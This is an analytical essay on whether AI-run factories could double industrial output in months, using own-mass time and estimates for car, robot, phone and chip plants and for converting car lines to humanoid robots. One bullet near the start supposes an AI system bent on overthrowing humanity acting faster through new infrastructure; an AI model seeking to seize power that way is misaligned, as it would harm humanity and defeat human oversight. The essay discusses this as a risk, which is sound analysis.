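# Factories That Make Their Own Weight in Goods, and What This Says About How Fast Industry Could Copy Itself

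## The argument and its steps

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in physical production, in which factories controlled by artificial intelligence (AI) make the machines, robots and buildings for more factories, which then do the same. Physical output in a rich economy now takes decades to double. People who take the idea seriously think it could double in about a year, or in months. One simple argument for this starts from the weight of factories and the goods they make.

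A car plant produces its own weight in cars within a few weeks. If it instead made the presses, robots, cranes and steel frames of another plant, it would copy itself in the same time. The two plants would then make two more, and the total would keep doubling. Nothing like this happens today, and the usual explanation is that a new plant needs workers, which factories can't make. If AI could run the plants and robots could do the manual work, factories would produce their own workforce, and industry could double in months.

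A few writers have made similar arguments, though they mostly count robots, money or tonnes of cars and do not weigh the factory itself. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023) that the question to ask about an automated industry is how long a set of computers, robots and factories takes to produce an equal set. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) took up Shulman's suggestion that car factories could switch to making robots. When Todd posted his estimates on a discussion forum as *Once robots can do physical jobs*, he said they contained little new for anyone who had followed Shulman. Later that year, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar treated the subject more generally in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they labelled as rough. The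 latest is Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), which uses US government records of what each industry buys from the others. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them to one of their two methods, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. The idea of a factory that copies itself is much older than their work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of such designs, lists a 100-ton lunar factory that NASA proposed in the early 1980s, which was meant to copy itself in a year.

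The speed matters to these writers for reasons that have little to do with cars. Shulman raised it because many people can picture AI growing very capable inside data centres but cannot see how that would change anything outside them. Davidson and Hadshar give four reasons:

- Some technologies cannot advance until someone builds the equipment for the experiments.
- A country that led in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage before others caught up.
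- An AI system that meant to overthrow humanity could do so sooner, since many of the routes run through new physical infrastructure.
- More factories mean more energy and more computer chips, which feed back into AI itself.

Binder also worries that governments, which have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, would need them much less once industry is automated. All of this depends more on doubling time than on industry's final size. A rival that starts two doubling times late faces a competitor with four times its production, and it matters a good deal whether that delay is six months or forty years.

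### Own-mass time and doubling time

Own-mass time (T) is a factory's weight divided by the weight of goods it produces per unit of time. A hypothetical plant that weighs 50,000 tonnes and ships 10,000 tonnes a week would have a T of 5 weeks.

Doubling time is how long a stock of factories and machines takes to double when its output goes back into it. It equals T if the plant must finish every part of its copy before any part starts work, but it is shorter if parts start work as they are finished. Suppose each week's output becomes working plant at the end of that week. After one week there are 60,000 tonnes of plant, so the second week adds 12,000 tonnes, the third 14,400 and the fourth 17,280. The total is then 103,680 tonnes, so the plant has doubled in under four weeks.

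Shrinking the step from a week to an instant gives the general formula. Let M be the weight of the plant. Output per unit of time is M/T, and if all of it becomes productive at once,

dM/dt = M/T, so M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/T).

M doubles when e^(t/T) equals 2, at t = T × ln 2, or about 0.69 T. For the made-up plant, that is roughly 3.5 weeks. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) uses the same relation. It caps a sector's growth rate at one divided by its payback time, which is the time its equipment needs to produce enough to replace itself, counting indirect inputs. Davidson and Hadshar, in their example of a factory that makes factories, ignore compounding and use T as the doubling time. The two conventions differ by about 30 per cent, which is small beside the other uncertainties, but it means that figures from different writers are not always directly comparable.

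Running the formula for a year shows how much it leaves out. At 3.5 weeks a doubling, the made-up plant would double fifteen times and end the year about 33,000 times heavier, at about 1.6 billion tonnes. None of the writers above expects anything like this from present-day technology. T × ln 2 is the doubling time of a plant whose growth nothing obstructs, so it is the shortest possible doubling time for a given T. T itself can change. A plant that went from one shift a day to three would ship about three times as much and cut its T to a third, provided its suppliers kept up.

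### Where the plant ends

T also depends on the plant boundary, meaning what one counts as the factory: the machinery alone, the machinery and the building, or the suppliers' plants as well. More made-up figures, for the same 10,000 tonnes of finished goods a week, illustrate how much the choice matters.

| What counts as the plant | Weight (tonnes) | T | T × ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery only | 10,000 | 1 week | 0.7 weeks |
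| Machinery and building | 50,000 | 5 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| The above, plus suppliers' plants | 200,000 | 20 weeks | 14 weeks |

The weight of plant grows from row to row, but output stays at 10,000 tonnes because the suppliers' parts leave the system inside the finished goods, and counting them separately would count them twice.

The widest boundary is the right one for a claim about industry copying itself, since everything the copy needs has to come from somewhere. A narrow boundary makes a plant look more productive than it is, because it counts the weight of goods made elsewhere. A parcel depot ships its own weight very quickly but makes nothing, and an assembly plant is partly a depot, since much of the weight that leaves it arrived as steel, tyres, seats and engines. Davidson and Hadshar picture a whole set of factories reproducing together, with some making parts for machines that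 make parts for other machines. They do not expect a single robot or factory to copy itself.

### What the inference needs

The argument starts from a plant that ships its own weight in five weeks and concludes that industry could double in months. This requires five assumptions, some more doubtful than others.

- **The output can be the right kind of thing.** Growth needs machine tools, robots, cranes and building materials, and a car plant makes cars. Shulman and Todd both point to the Second World War, when car makers went over to military production within a few years. The assumption does not require every plant to make plants, only that the mix of production shift far enough. That is still a large shift. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder notes that the present US economy has too many services and consumer goods, and too little mining and heavy manufacturing, to grow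 at anything near its fastest possible rate.

- **Bought-in parts can also be made.** This is the plant boundary again, seen from the supply side. An essay on a machine shop that copies itself, *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, shows the difficulty well. Its designer concedes that the smallest system able to reproduce itself physically is the entire economy, and gets round this by buying things in. The proposed shop is a metal shed of about 50 kilograms, which takes in a 60-kilogram package of castings, electronics and other parts and builds a second shed. Even after the sheds have built a steel mill of their own, each copy still needs about a kilogram of supplies from outside, the electronics among them. By weight the shed makes nearly all of itself, and yet without that kilogram it makes no copy.

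- **All output is reinvested.** If only a share s of output goes back into plant, the doubling time stretches to T × ln 2 divided by s. With s at one fifth, the made-up plant takes 17 weeks instead of 3.5. One fifth is roughly today's figure: replying to a reader under the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its two authors put consumption at 80 per cent of output and granted that the analysis takes reinvestment to be total. Binder observes that most of the remaining fifth merely replaces worn-out equipment. His answer is that people reinvest little now because extra factories would have no one to staff them, and that automation would remove the reason. Competition between firms and between states would then push the share up.

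A reader of Binder's Part 1 objected that production serves people, and nobody wants a new car every other day. Another reader replied that an arms race or a project to remake the world has no natural limit. Such demand seems possible, but relying on it makes this a forecast about what governments and owners will want rather than about factories.

- **New plants start without delay.** The formula has each tonne at work the instant it leaves the line. Real plants have a build lag, the time between making the parts of a new factory and that factory reaching full output, and a lag of many months would swamp an own-mass time of a few weeks. Binder's Part 1 begins with instant installation, as the formula does, and adds lags afterwards.

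- **AI can direct machines and robots as well as skilled workers do.** Everything else in the argument is conditional on this one, and it does not hold yet. Todd wrote at the start of 2025 that robots barely had the dexterity of a toddler. By August 2026 Binder could point to systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, though he did not think current AI was close to AGI.

Binder defends the last assumption by arguing that the machine bodies are already good enough and only the control is missing. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since done surgery and undersea construction the same way. These examples show that a machine under competent control can do skilled work. They are weaker evidence about speed, because operators accepted remote control only where a person could not be present, whereas in a car plant a few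 seconds per car matter.

Shulman's fallback, if robots are not yet available, is that an AI could coach ordinary workers through a phone and a headset, giving them the skills to do the manual work. Davidson and Hadshar make this the first stage of their scenario. It would raise output, but the number of workers, which is fixed in the short run, would still limit it.

The assumption also doesn't have to hold for every task. Binder reasons that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move over to it, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. This requires that the freed workers can do the remaining task. They can load trucks, but fitting and calibrating fine mechanisms takes long training, so if that were the remaining task, labour would run short much earlier.

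### Two objections

Critics can dispute any of the five assumptions, but two objections concern the use of weight itself. The first is that weight is the wrong measure. A kilogram of car door is stamped sheet steel, while a kilogram of machine tool may include surfaces ground to a few thousandths of a millimetre, which take far more machine time. A plant that produces its own weight in cars within weeks might therefore need much longer to produce its own weight in the equipment that fills it. Shulman himself allows that cars are worth somewhat less per kilogram than high-end robots. If so, a tonne-for-tonne comparison needs a correction of unknown size.

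The other complaint is that precision components are the hard part. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that software copies itself almost instantly, whereas each robot has to be built in a factory from physical components. Some of those components are light, intricate and scarce. Shulman thought hands were probably the scarcest, partly because so few are made, and said production would grow once there was software able to use them. Todd granted that the parts for fine motor control might stay difficult to manufacture. A reader who commented under his article argued that cars are simple and forgiving products, while robots with many finely toleranced joints are more like surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which workers still build largely by hand. The reader thought scaling up would take twenty years. A total by weight can hide this problem completely,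 because precision parts make up so little of it.

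## Weighing real plants: cars, robots and electronics

A real plant's output is easier to find than its weight, because car makers and journalists count the cars. An engineer could add up the steel and concrete from the plant's drawings, but the owner usually keeps those. People usually work out the weight from floor area instead, so the weights that follow are estimates or assumptions.

### Car plants

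Slashdot's *Tesla Now Runs the Most Productive Auto Factory In America* reports Bloomberg's comparison of production at more than 70 car plants in 2021. Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, led North America with an average of 8,550 cars a week. Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, made 8,427, BMW's in Spartanburg, South Carolina, made 8,343, and Ford's truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, made 5,564. At about 1.8 tonnes a car, Fremont produced some 15,400 tonnes a week, or 800,000 tonnes over the year. Ford's trucks are heavier than Tesla's cars, but they would have to average 2.8 tonnes each for Dearborn to match Fremont's tonnage. Parts were short throughout the industry in 2021, so some of these plants were probably running below capacity.

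If Fremont's machinery (the presses, welding robots, conveyors and paint shop) weighs 50,000 tonnes, the plant ships that weight in goods in a little over 3 weeks. If the building and its foundations bring the total to 500,000 tonnes, T is 32 weeks. Counting everything on the site instead of only the machines would therefore make T ten times longer.

Floor area gives a rough check on both assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, which implies about 410,000 square metres of floor for Fremont's output. Over that area, 50,000 tonnes of machinery comes to 120 kilograms per square metre, which seems reasonable for a plant with heavy presses in one hall and long stretches of open assembly line in the others. The 500,000-tonne total comes to 1.2 tonnes per square metre. A concrete slab a quarter of a metre thick weighs 0.6 tonnes per square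 metre, before counting footings, frame, roof or machines, so the true total could be somewhat lower than 500,000 tonnes but is unlikely to be five times lower.

A footnote in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become far more capable than people within a few years, estimates the weight and output of another Tesla plant, in Shanghai. It compares the plant, which has 4.5 million square feet of floor, with the Empire State Building, which has 2.77 million and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, the plant would weigh about 590,000 US tons, or 540,000 tonnes. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. Dividing the plant's weight by its yearly output gives a T of about 21 weeks. The footnote doesn't calculate T, and says only that the factory probably weighs well under a million tons and puts out 1.5 million.

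The scenario's estimate is meant to be cautious, on the reasoning that a skyscraper must be heavier per square foot than a factory because its lower floors have to carry the upper ones. That is probably right for the frame but less clear for the rest, since every square foot of a single-storey factory needs its own ground slab and roof, and presses need deep foundations. The footnote also has no separate entry for machinery. Still, a skyscraper's 1.3 tonnes per square metre is close enough to the 1.2 assumed for Fremont that a large car plant, including its building, probably weighs a few hundred thousand tonnes, though the similarity of the two figures is not a measurement.

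T also falls as a new plant raises its output. Shanghai tripled its output to nearly 486,000 cars in 2021, from about 160,000 the year before. If the site had weighed 540,000 tonnes throughout, T would have fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to 32 weeks in 2021, and would reach 21 weeks at 750,000 cars. The site was probably growing too, so the real improvement was smaller. But a new plant will always have a long T in its first year, and so will a copy of an existing factory. Musk said in late 2021 that he wanted 50 per cent more output from both Fremont and Shanghai. If Fremont managed that without expanding, its T would fall from 32 weeks to about 22.

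### What people have claimed

According to *AI 2027*, a modern car plant produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year, a modest claim compared with the footnote beneath it. *AI 2027* then suggests that a fully robotic economy might therefore reproduce itself in less than a year if it had raw materials. The problem is that the ratio covers only one assembly plant, while the conclusion also covers everything that supplies it. Elsewhere, *AI 2027* gives an autonomous robot economy a doubling time of about a year, two and a half times the 21 weeks that its own numbers imply for the Shanghai plant. The longer time leaves some room for suppliers, though perhaps not enough.

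The scenario also mentions much shorter times, of weeks and then hours, but these are based on insects and bacteria rather than car plants. Its writers compare themselves to the inventors of the steam engine trying to guess how long a modern car factory would take to make its own weight in cars. They also say they broadly agree with an earlier Forethought treatment of the industrial explosion, so their figure is not an independent check on it.

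Robin Hanson made an earlier and bolder version of the claim in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagined an economy staffed by emulations of human brains running on computers, and estimated that it would double every few weeks. According to his summary of the chapter on growth, he based the estimate partly on "the time for factories to duplicate their mass today" and partly on how growth rates jumped between the eras of foraging, farming and industry. The summary doesn't specify which factories he meant or whether their mass includes the buildings. It is also unclear whether "duplicate their mass" means producing an equal weight of any goods or building an actual copy of the factory, which is very different. A car plant can produce the weight of its machinery in cars in a few weeks, but it takes five to eight months to produce the weight of the machinery and building together.

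Hanson expects that in a fast-growing economy capital would become less durable, and that builders would quickly put up modular structures that don't last as long as ours. This matters for Fremont because buildings account for about nine-tenths of its assumed weight. His view makes sense, since an owner who expects to replace a factory within a few years has little reason to pour a floor that will last fifty. If a lighter shed halved the building's weight, Fremont's T would drop from 32 weeks to about 18. Presses would still need solid foundations, which limits how much weight builders could save.

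*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* estimates copying time differently, using weight only to find the cost of materials. It treats a machine tool as a block of steel, subtracts the price of the steel from the price of the machine, and counts the rest as labour, which robot arms supply at human speed. With invented prices, for example, a one-tonne machine tool might sell for $50,000 and contain $1,000 of steel. At $50 an hour, the remaining $49,000 buys 980 hours of work, or about six weeks for one arm working nonstop. A shop with one arm for each machine would then take about six weeks to make a second set of machines.

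The essay points out that this overstates the labour, since the price of a machine also pays for transport, marketing and profit. There is also an error in the other direction, because part of the price pays for bearings, gears and the use of other companies' equipment, which an arm in a machine shop can't replace by working longer. The electronics again come from outside. The method is plausible, but no one has timed a shop doing it. It makes copying time depend on the hours of work per machine, so a heavier machine that needed no more work would take no longer to copy.

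### Parts that arrive already made

Like any assembly plant, Fremont ships a good deal of weight in parts made by other factories, and its tonnage doesn't show how much. A plant that stamped its own panels and wound its own motors would ship the same weight as one that bought them.

Car plants differ a good deal in how many of their own parts they make. Bloomberg described Musk's ideal factory as vertically integrated, meaning it makes more of its own parts instead of buying them. Such a plant needs more floor and more machines for the same number of cars, so its own-mass time can be longer than that of a plant that buys nearly everything, even though it is closer to being able to copy itself. Bloomberg's ranking doesn't account for this difference either. One Slashdot reader complained that it compared the rate of output from a single site and ignored what went in.

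Correcting for this means adding the plants that supply the parts and steel. If the share of those plants that serves Fremont weighs three times as much as Fremont, the whole group would weigh 2 million tonnes and still ship 15,400 tonnes of cars a week, so T would be 130 weeks. Even with instant reinvestment, which cuts the time by about a third, the group would need 90 weeks to double, compared with 22 for the assembly plant alone. The factor of three is a guess, and a careful count of energy, mills and mines could raise or lower it a lot. But a modest multiple is enough to push a car plant's own-mass time past the one-year mark in *AI 2027*.

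A car plant's floor is mostly concrete, and a tonne of concrete takes far less work to make than a tonne of car. Counting the building at full weight therefore makes the plant look harder to copy than it is, while leaving out the suppliers makes it look easier. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

### Robot plants by floor area

The argument for an industrial explosion depends on factories that make robots, and robot factories do much worse than car factories on this measure. Epoch AI based its estimate for humanoid robots on RoboFab, a plant built by the American robot maker Agility. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet of floor and a stated target of 10,000 robots a year. Epoch AI assumed the target was somewhat optimistic, took 60 per cent of it, and estimated an output of about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. That is almost the same as the number of cars a car factory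 makes per square foot.

The car and robot plants make similar numbers of machines per square foot, but the robots weigh much less. At 1.8 tonnes per car, 0.1 cars per square foot is about 1,900 kilograms of goods per square metre per year. If a humanoid weighs 60 kilograms, 0.09 humanoids per square foot is about 58 kilograms per square metre per year, or about one-thirtieth of the weight of cars made on the same floor area.

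If RoboFab's building weighs 1.3 tonnes per square metre, as the Empire State Building does, this gives a plant of about 8,400 tonnes. It would ship 360 tonnes of robots a year, so its own-mass time, T, would be 23 years. A light industrial shed might weigh half as much per square metre, which would cut T to about 12 years and leave the conclusion much the same.

Those figures assume output that RoboFab has not reached. Epoch AI puts its present production at around 150 to 500 robots a year, or 9 to 30 tonnes, which makes T somewhere between 280 and 930 years. This is weak evidence of what the plant could do. Epoch AI notes that people buy most humanoids today for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work, and a factory has no reason to build robots it can't sell.

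The density could rise, since makers have invested little in automated lines for a product that so few people buy. A car covers about nine square metres and a standing robot less than one, so a mature line could probably fit more robots into the same space. If it fitted in five times as many, RoboFab's T would drop from 23 years to between four and five. Epoch AI found about the same density for factories that make four-legged robots, which suggests the figure isn't specific to humanoids, though it may only reflect how young both industries are.

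Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take around 110 million square feet of factory, or about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Those robots would weigh 600,000 tonnes. The same floor space would produce 11 million cars a year, weighing 20 million tonnes, if it matched the output per square foot of car factories. Anyone who converts car output into robot output tonne for tonne is assuming that this gap can close.

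Robot arms of the kind that weld car bodies fall in between. The closest real example of a factory that makes its own workforce is a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc opened in January 1981. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, industrial robots there built other robots with almost no human intervention, and the plant ran one or two shifts out of three with nobody present. The survey gives the plant's cost and expected sales in dollars, which allows a comparison by value, but it doesn't give the weight of the plant or the robots.

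Estimating T for a modern arm plant requires assumptions. A plant that makes 50,000 arms a year at 250 kilograms each, with the same floor area per unit as a car plant, would have 500,000 square feet and weigh about 60,000 tonnes. It would ship 12,500 tonnes a year, so T would be nearly five years. Arms range from models that sit on a bench to ones that lift a car body, so the true figure for a particular plant could easily be half or double that. Epoch AI counts about 570,000 arms made worldwide in 2025. At 250 kilograms each, they would weigh as much as the cars that Fremont ships in nine weeks.

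### Phones and chips

The measure stops making sense for electronics. A hypothetical, very large phone plant that assembles 500,000 phones a day, each weighing 200 grams, ships 100 tonnes a day, or 36,500 tonnes a year. If its buildings and machines weigh 500,000 tonnes, as Fremont's might, its own-mass time is about 14 years. Most people would still call the factory fast and productive, because its own-mass time is long due to the small size of its product.

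A chip factory is the extreme case. Chips are made on thin silicon discs called wafers. The standard large wafer is 300 millimetres across and weighs about 128 grams, so a factory that finished 100,000 of them a month would ship just over 150 tonnes of silicon a year. Fremont shipped that weight in cars about every hundred minutes. If the chip factory also weighs 500,000 tonnes, its T is about 3,300 years. The true figure would be slightly higher, because part of each wafer ends up as waste.

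The table below compares these plants. Output at Fremont, Shanghai and RoboFab is based on published unit counts or targets. The weights of those three plants are estimates or assumptions, and the arm, phone and chip plants are entirely hypothetical.

| Plant | Weight of plant (tonnes) | Goods per year (tonnes) | Own-mass time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont in 2021, machinery only | 50,000 | 800,000 | 3 weeks |
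| Fremont in 2021, with building | 500,000 | 800,000 | 32 weeks |
| Shanghai at 750,000 cars, with building | 540,000 | 1,360,000 | 21 weeks |
| Robot-arm plant | 60,000 | 12,500 | 5 years |
| RoboFab at 60% of its target | 8,400 | 360 | 23 years |
| RoboFab at present output | 8,400 | 9 to 30 | 280 to 930 years |
| Phone assembly plant | 500,000 | 36,500 | 14 years |
| Chip factory | 500,000 | 150 | 3,300 years |

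The chip factory in the last row is slow by weight because people want chips for what they do, and a gram of chip does a great deal. Its T of 3,300 years is therefore not an estimate of how long the chip industry needs to double. The car plant's 3 weeks in the first row doesn't show that car plants are good at making factories either. A low T can mean that a plant is productive, or just that its product is heavy and it only does the final steps.

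### When plants make different things

What counts for copying is the own-mass time of a group of plants that together make everything a new group needs. There is a simple way to combine them. Suppose that a fraction x₁ of the weight of a new group consists of goods from one kind of plant, with own-mass time T₁, a fraction x₂ comes from another kind with own-mass time T₂, and so on. To add one tonne of new plant each week, the group has to make x₁ tonnes of the first kind of goods each week, which takes x₁T₁ tonnes of existing plant. The same goes for the others. The total weight of plant needed for each tonne of weekly growth is the own-mass time of the group:

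T = x₁T₁ + x₂T₂ + x₃T₃ + …

This shows that a slow plant's T counts only in proportion to its goods' share of the finished factory's weight. For example, Epoch AI estimates that building a Tesla-scale plant takes 2,000 workers and that running a car plant takes two to three times as many people as building it, so perhaps 6,000. If humanoids replaced all 6,000, they would weigh 360 tonnes, or 0.07 per cent of a 500,000-tonne plant. Even if the robot factory's T were 23 years, the robots would add less than a week to the group's T, and 20,000 robots would add about three weeks.

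So the thirtyfold gap between car plants and robot plants is a smaller obstacle to copying factories than it first appears, at least while robots make up so little of a factory's weight. It is a much larger obstacle to the plan to switch car plants to making robots by the million, because robots would then be the whole output. At RoboFab's present production, the 6,000 robots would add 10 to 35 weeks, so the humanoid industry does have to become much more efficient before the added time is negligible.

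Chips have such a long T that even a trace of them matters. If every tonne of new plant contained 10 grams of silicon, the chip factories would add about 1.7 weeks to the group's T. At 100 grams a tonne they would add 17 weeks, more than half the time Fremont takes to make its own mass, building included. At a kilogram a tonne they would add more than three years. The motors and controllers in a car plant probably need silicon at the lower end of this range. An industry run by AI would also need computers for the AI, which could raise the figure considerably.

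The sum still leaves out the mills, mines and power stations that supply each plant, and it counts a chip factory's floor as no harder to build than a warehouse's. But it allows heavy and light goods to be compared on the same basis, which a single plant's ratio can't do. Calculating it requires a list of what a factory contains by weight and an own-mass time for the plants that make each item.

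## Turning the car industry's tonnage into robots

The best-known argument from weight is based on the mass of a factory's output, not of the factory itself. Carl Shulman told Patel that if car makers produced the same mass of robots as they now do of cars, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year. He didn't spell out the arithmetic, but he put car production at over 60 million a year. At 1.5 tonnes each, 60 million cars weigh 90 billion kilograms, which is enough for a billion robots of 90 kilograms each, about the weight of a large man.

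Shulman wanted to use the car industry to make robots because the robot industry is so small. It makes hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year and earns tens of billions of dollars, while car makers earn over $2 trillion. He then imagined robot production growing to ten times the size of today's car industry, or ten billion humanoids a year, when human manual labor would no longer matter much to output.

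He gave two reasons for thinking the conversion feasible. First, even in an advanced factory, he said, workers spend most of their time looking at things or deciding what to change, and only a limited part working with their hands. If AI did the looking and deciding, and coached people through the manual work, the same workers could do far more of it, and office workers could join them. Second, he argued that most of the wage bill pays for education and skill, which AI would supply, so robots would cost much less to make. That would help offset their higher value per kilogram. But if the car industry has too few of some machines, such as those for cutting small gears, cheaper and better-directed workers will help only a little.

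Todd does a similar calculation, starting from 90 million vehicles a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. Shulman's lower vehicle count probably leaves out vans and trucks. At 80 kilograms a robot, Todd's total would make 1.7 billion robots. He assumes that conversion loses half the capacity, which leaves about 840 million, and rounds this to a billion a year, "perhaps in under 5 years".

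At today's price of about $100,000 each, a billion humanoids a year would cost $100 trillion. That is at least the size of the world economy, if the car industry is 2 or 3 per cent of it, as Shulman says. Todd assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, as they did for solar panels, so a thousandfold increase would bring the price down to about $10,000. He thinks a further tenfold fall is plausible because a humanoid uses about a tenth of the material in a car. He then doubles the resulting $1,000 to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay expensive.

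However, a thousandfold increase on today's output is only 10 million robots a year. Continuing the 20 per cent rule to a billion a year gives a price of about $2,500, so Todd could have reached nearly the same price without the argument about materials. The result depends heavily on the percentage used. Todd cites estimates from other industries of between 5 and 40 per cent, and at 5 per cent a robot would still cost over $40,000 at a billion a year.

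The five-year timeline is harder to defend. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years means growing tenfold every year, and Todd acknowledged in the discussion of *Once robots can do physical jobs* that wartime production did not grow quite that fast. He calculates that without car factories, output that doubled every year would take 17 years to reach a billion. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expected it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a first working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

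### Equal weight or equal numbers

Some of Todd's readers doubted that car production could be converted into robot production kilogram for kilogram. One wrote that the estimate needed a large adjustment because a robot has more different motors and joints than a whole car. Another suggested that 1,500 kilograms of humanoid might take twice as much processing as the same weight of car, with a small share of the weight needing ten times as much. Todd accepted the factor of two and said he should have included it. He also said he often updates his articles, so the 50 per cent in the current version may already be this correction, in which case halving his estimate of a billion again would count it twice.

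There were arguments on the other side. Cars and humanoids both contain batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors, and one reader thought their tolerances were similar too. Car plants also need some very expensive equipment that robot plants don't, such as the gigapress, a huge machine that casts large sections of a car body in one piece. Todd added that robot parts are lighter, which he understood to make the work easier.

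Nobody in the discussion measured the factor of two, but counting parts gives a rough check on it. Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, according to 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a Chinese news report on the factory. The usual figure for a car is about 30,000, counting every screw. One car weighs as much as 17 robots of 90 kilograms, which would have 170,000 parts between them, nearly six times as many as the car. Parts are a crude measure of work, since a screw takes seconds and a finger joint may take much longer, but the count suggests that a factor of two is optimistic about the robots.

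The conversion can also be estimated by floor space. At Epoch AI's densities of 0.1 cars and 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, a converted plant would make roughly one robot for each car it used to make. Plants that build 60 million cars a year have about 600 million square feet, enough to make 54 million humanoids, or about a twentieth of Shulman's billion. Todd's 90 million vehicles would become 81 million robots, about a tenth of his estimate.

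Both readings have weak support. The equal-weight reading assumes the whole supply chain converts along with the assembly plants, but the equipment used to make seats, tyres and windscreens is little use for making robots. The floor-space reading relies on the output target of one plant, RoboFab. At RoboFab's present output per square foot, factories covering 600 million square feet would make only 1 to 4 million robots a year.

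The density of 0.09 could easily be too low for a mature industry, though, because robot makers have barely begun to learn how to use floor space well, which car makers have been doing for a century. If robot makers learned to make five times as many robots in the same space, the 54 million would become 270 million.

### Tesla's converted line

Tesla has tried converting a car line to robots at its Fremont factory, where it stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May 2026. Dnistran's *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots* reports that stripping out the line took 46 days. In October, Tesla told shareholders that it had started making Optimus in the same space (Infobae, *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus*, 2026).

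Tesla aims to make a million robots a year. The old line could make 100,000 cars a year, according to the robotics newsletter Smartotics (2026), which isn't a strong source. If that is right, Tesla plans to make ten robots in place of each car, about eleven times as many as Epoch AI's densities imply. The robots would still weigh much less in total than the cars. Smartotics gives Optimus's weight as 57 kilograms, so a million would weigh 57,000 tonnes, while 100,000 of the old cars, at roughly 2.2 tonnes each, weighed 220,000 tonnes.

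The table below applies each reading to plants that now build 60 million cars a year.

| Reading | Robots per car | Robots per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, 90 kg robots | 17 | 1 billion |
| Tesla's target for Fremont | 10 | 600 million |
| Equal weight, halved for extra processing | 8 | 500 million |
| Equal number of parts | 3 | 180 million |
| Equal floor space, Epoch AI's densities | 0.9 | 54 million |
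| Equal floor space, RoboFab's present output | 0.02 to 0.07 | 1 to 4 million |

If Tesla met its target, the answer would be within a factor of two of Shulman's. Infobae reports that Tesla lists the line as in its "initial ramp" and has published no production figure. Musk hopes to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, about a million a year, but he warned investors that output would grow slowly, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Shulman said in 2023 that Musk's robot might take a lot longer than promised.

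Tesla also reused little of the car line. 财联社 reports that workers removed it and installed new equipment, including production lines bought from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for actuators (the motor units that move the joints), batteries and other components. Tesla kept the building, which was nine-tenths of the plant's weight in the earlier estimate for Fremont, so by weight a conversion like this saves most of a new factory. But it doesn't save the machinery, which takes skill and machine time to make. Infobae says Tesla also described the line as the hardest to scale up in its history, because no supply chain for humanoid robots exists. This is evidence against the idea that the car industry's suppliers can simply switch over.

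Tens of millions of robots a year is therefore a better-supported estimate than a billion for the first years of a conversion. Even 54 million would be more than 3,000 times the roughly 16,000 humanoids that Epoch AI estimates were made in 2025. If Tesla reaches 20,000 a week on that floor, the case for hundreds of millions a year will be much stronger. The difference matters because billions of people do physical work. Robots could match their numbers within a few years at a billion a year, but would need decades at 54 million, even if none wore out.

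### Cars, batteries and repairs

Not every car plant would convert, since people would still want cars, and one reader pointed out that they would want them more if fewer were made. Todd replied that converting half the factories would still give half a billion robots a year, which hardly changes an estimate meant to be right only to within a factor of ten. The arithmetic seems fair, but the line Tesla gave up was selling about 30,000 cars a year, less than a third of its capacity, and Tesla kept the lines for its popular models. Other owners would probably also start with their underused lines, and would need much higher profits from robots before they gave up a busy one.

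Todd also passed on a suggestion that the batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production, which looks too high. Smartotics lists Optimus's battery at 2.3 kilowatt-hours, so a billion robots would need 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, compared with current world output of 2 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Adamas Intelligence, a battery metals and rare earths research firm, estimates that ten billion humanoids would take 14 times current annual lithium production, which works out to 1.4 times for one billion. Its managing director told S&P Global that ten billion robots would take more than ten times current production. The tenfold claim therefore fits ten billion robots much better than one billion.

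Converting the car industry would also free some of the lithium. A typical electric car's battery holds about 60 kilowatt-hours, enough for 26 robots. Robots working around the clock might wear out their batteries and need a second set, but the requirement would still be far below ten times current output.

Magnets are a bigger problem. A reader of Todd's post warned that neodymium, a rare-earth metal used in the strong magnets inside compact motors, was already in short supply. By Adamas Intelligence's figures, a billion robots would need almost 19 times the world's current yearly output of these magnets, and 54 million would need about one year's output. The firm notes that other magnets or types of motor could reduce the need, though some alternatives use more copper.

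The most detailed argument was about maintenance. Todd assumed that a robot would work day and night for three years and that upkeep would cost a third of its price each year. One reader described flights to Monterrey, Mexico, full of technicians going to service factory equipment, and expected robots to need the same attention. Todd answered that once robots were widespread, repair shops would be as common as car garages. The reader then compared robots with cars. An average American car covers 45,000 miles in three years, but one that ran 20 hours a day would cover about a million and need 22 times the maintenance, or around 220 per cent of its price.

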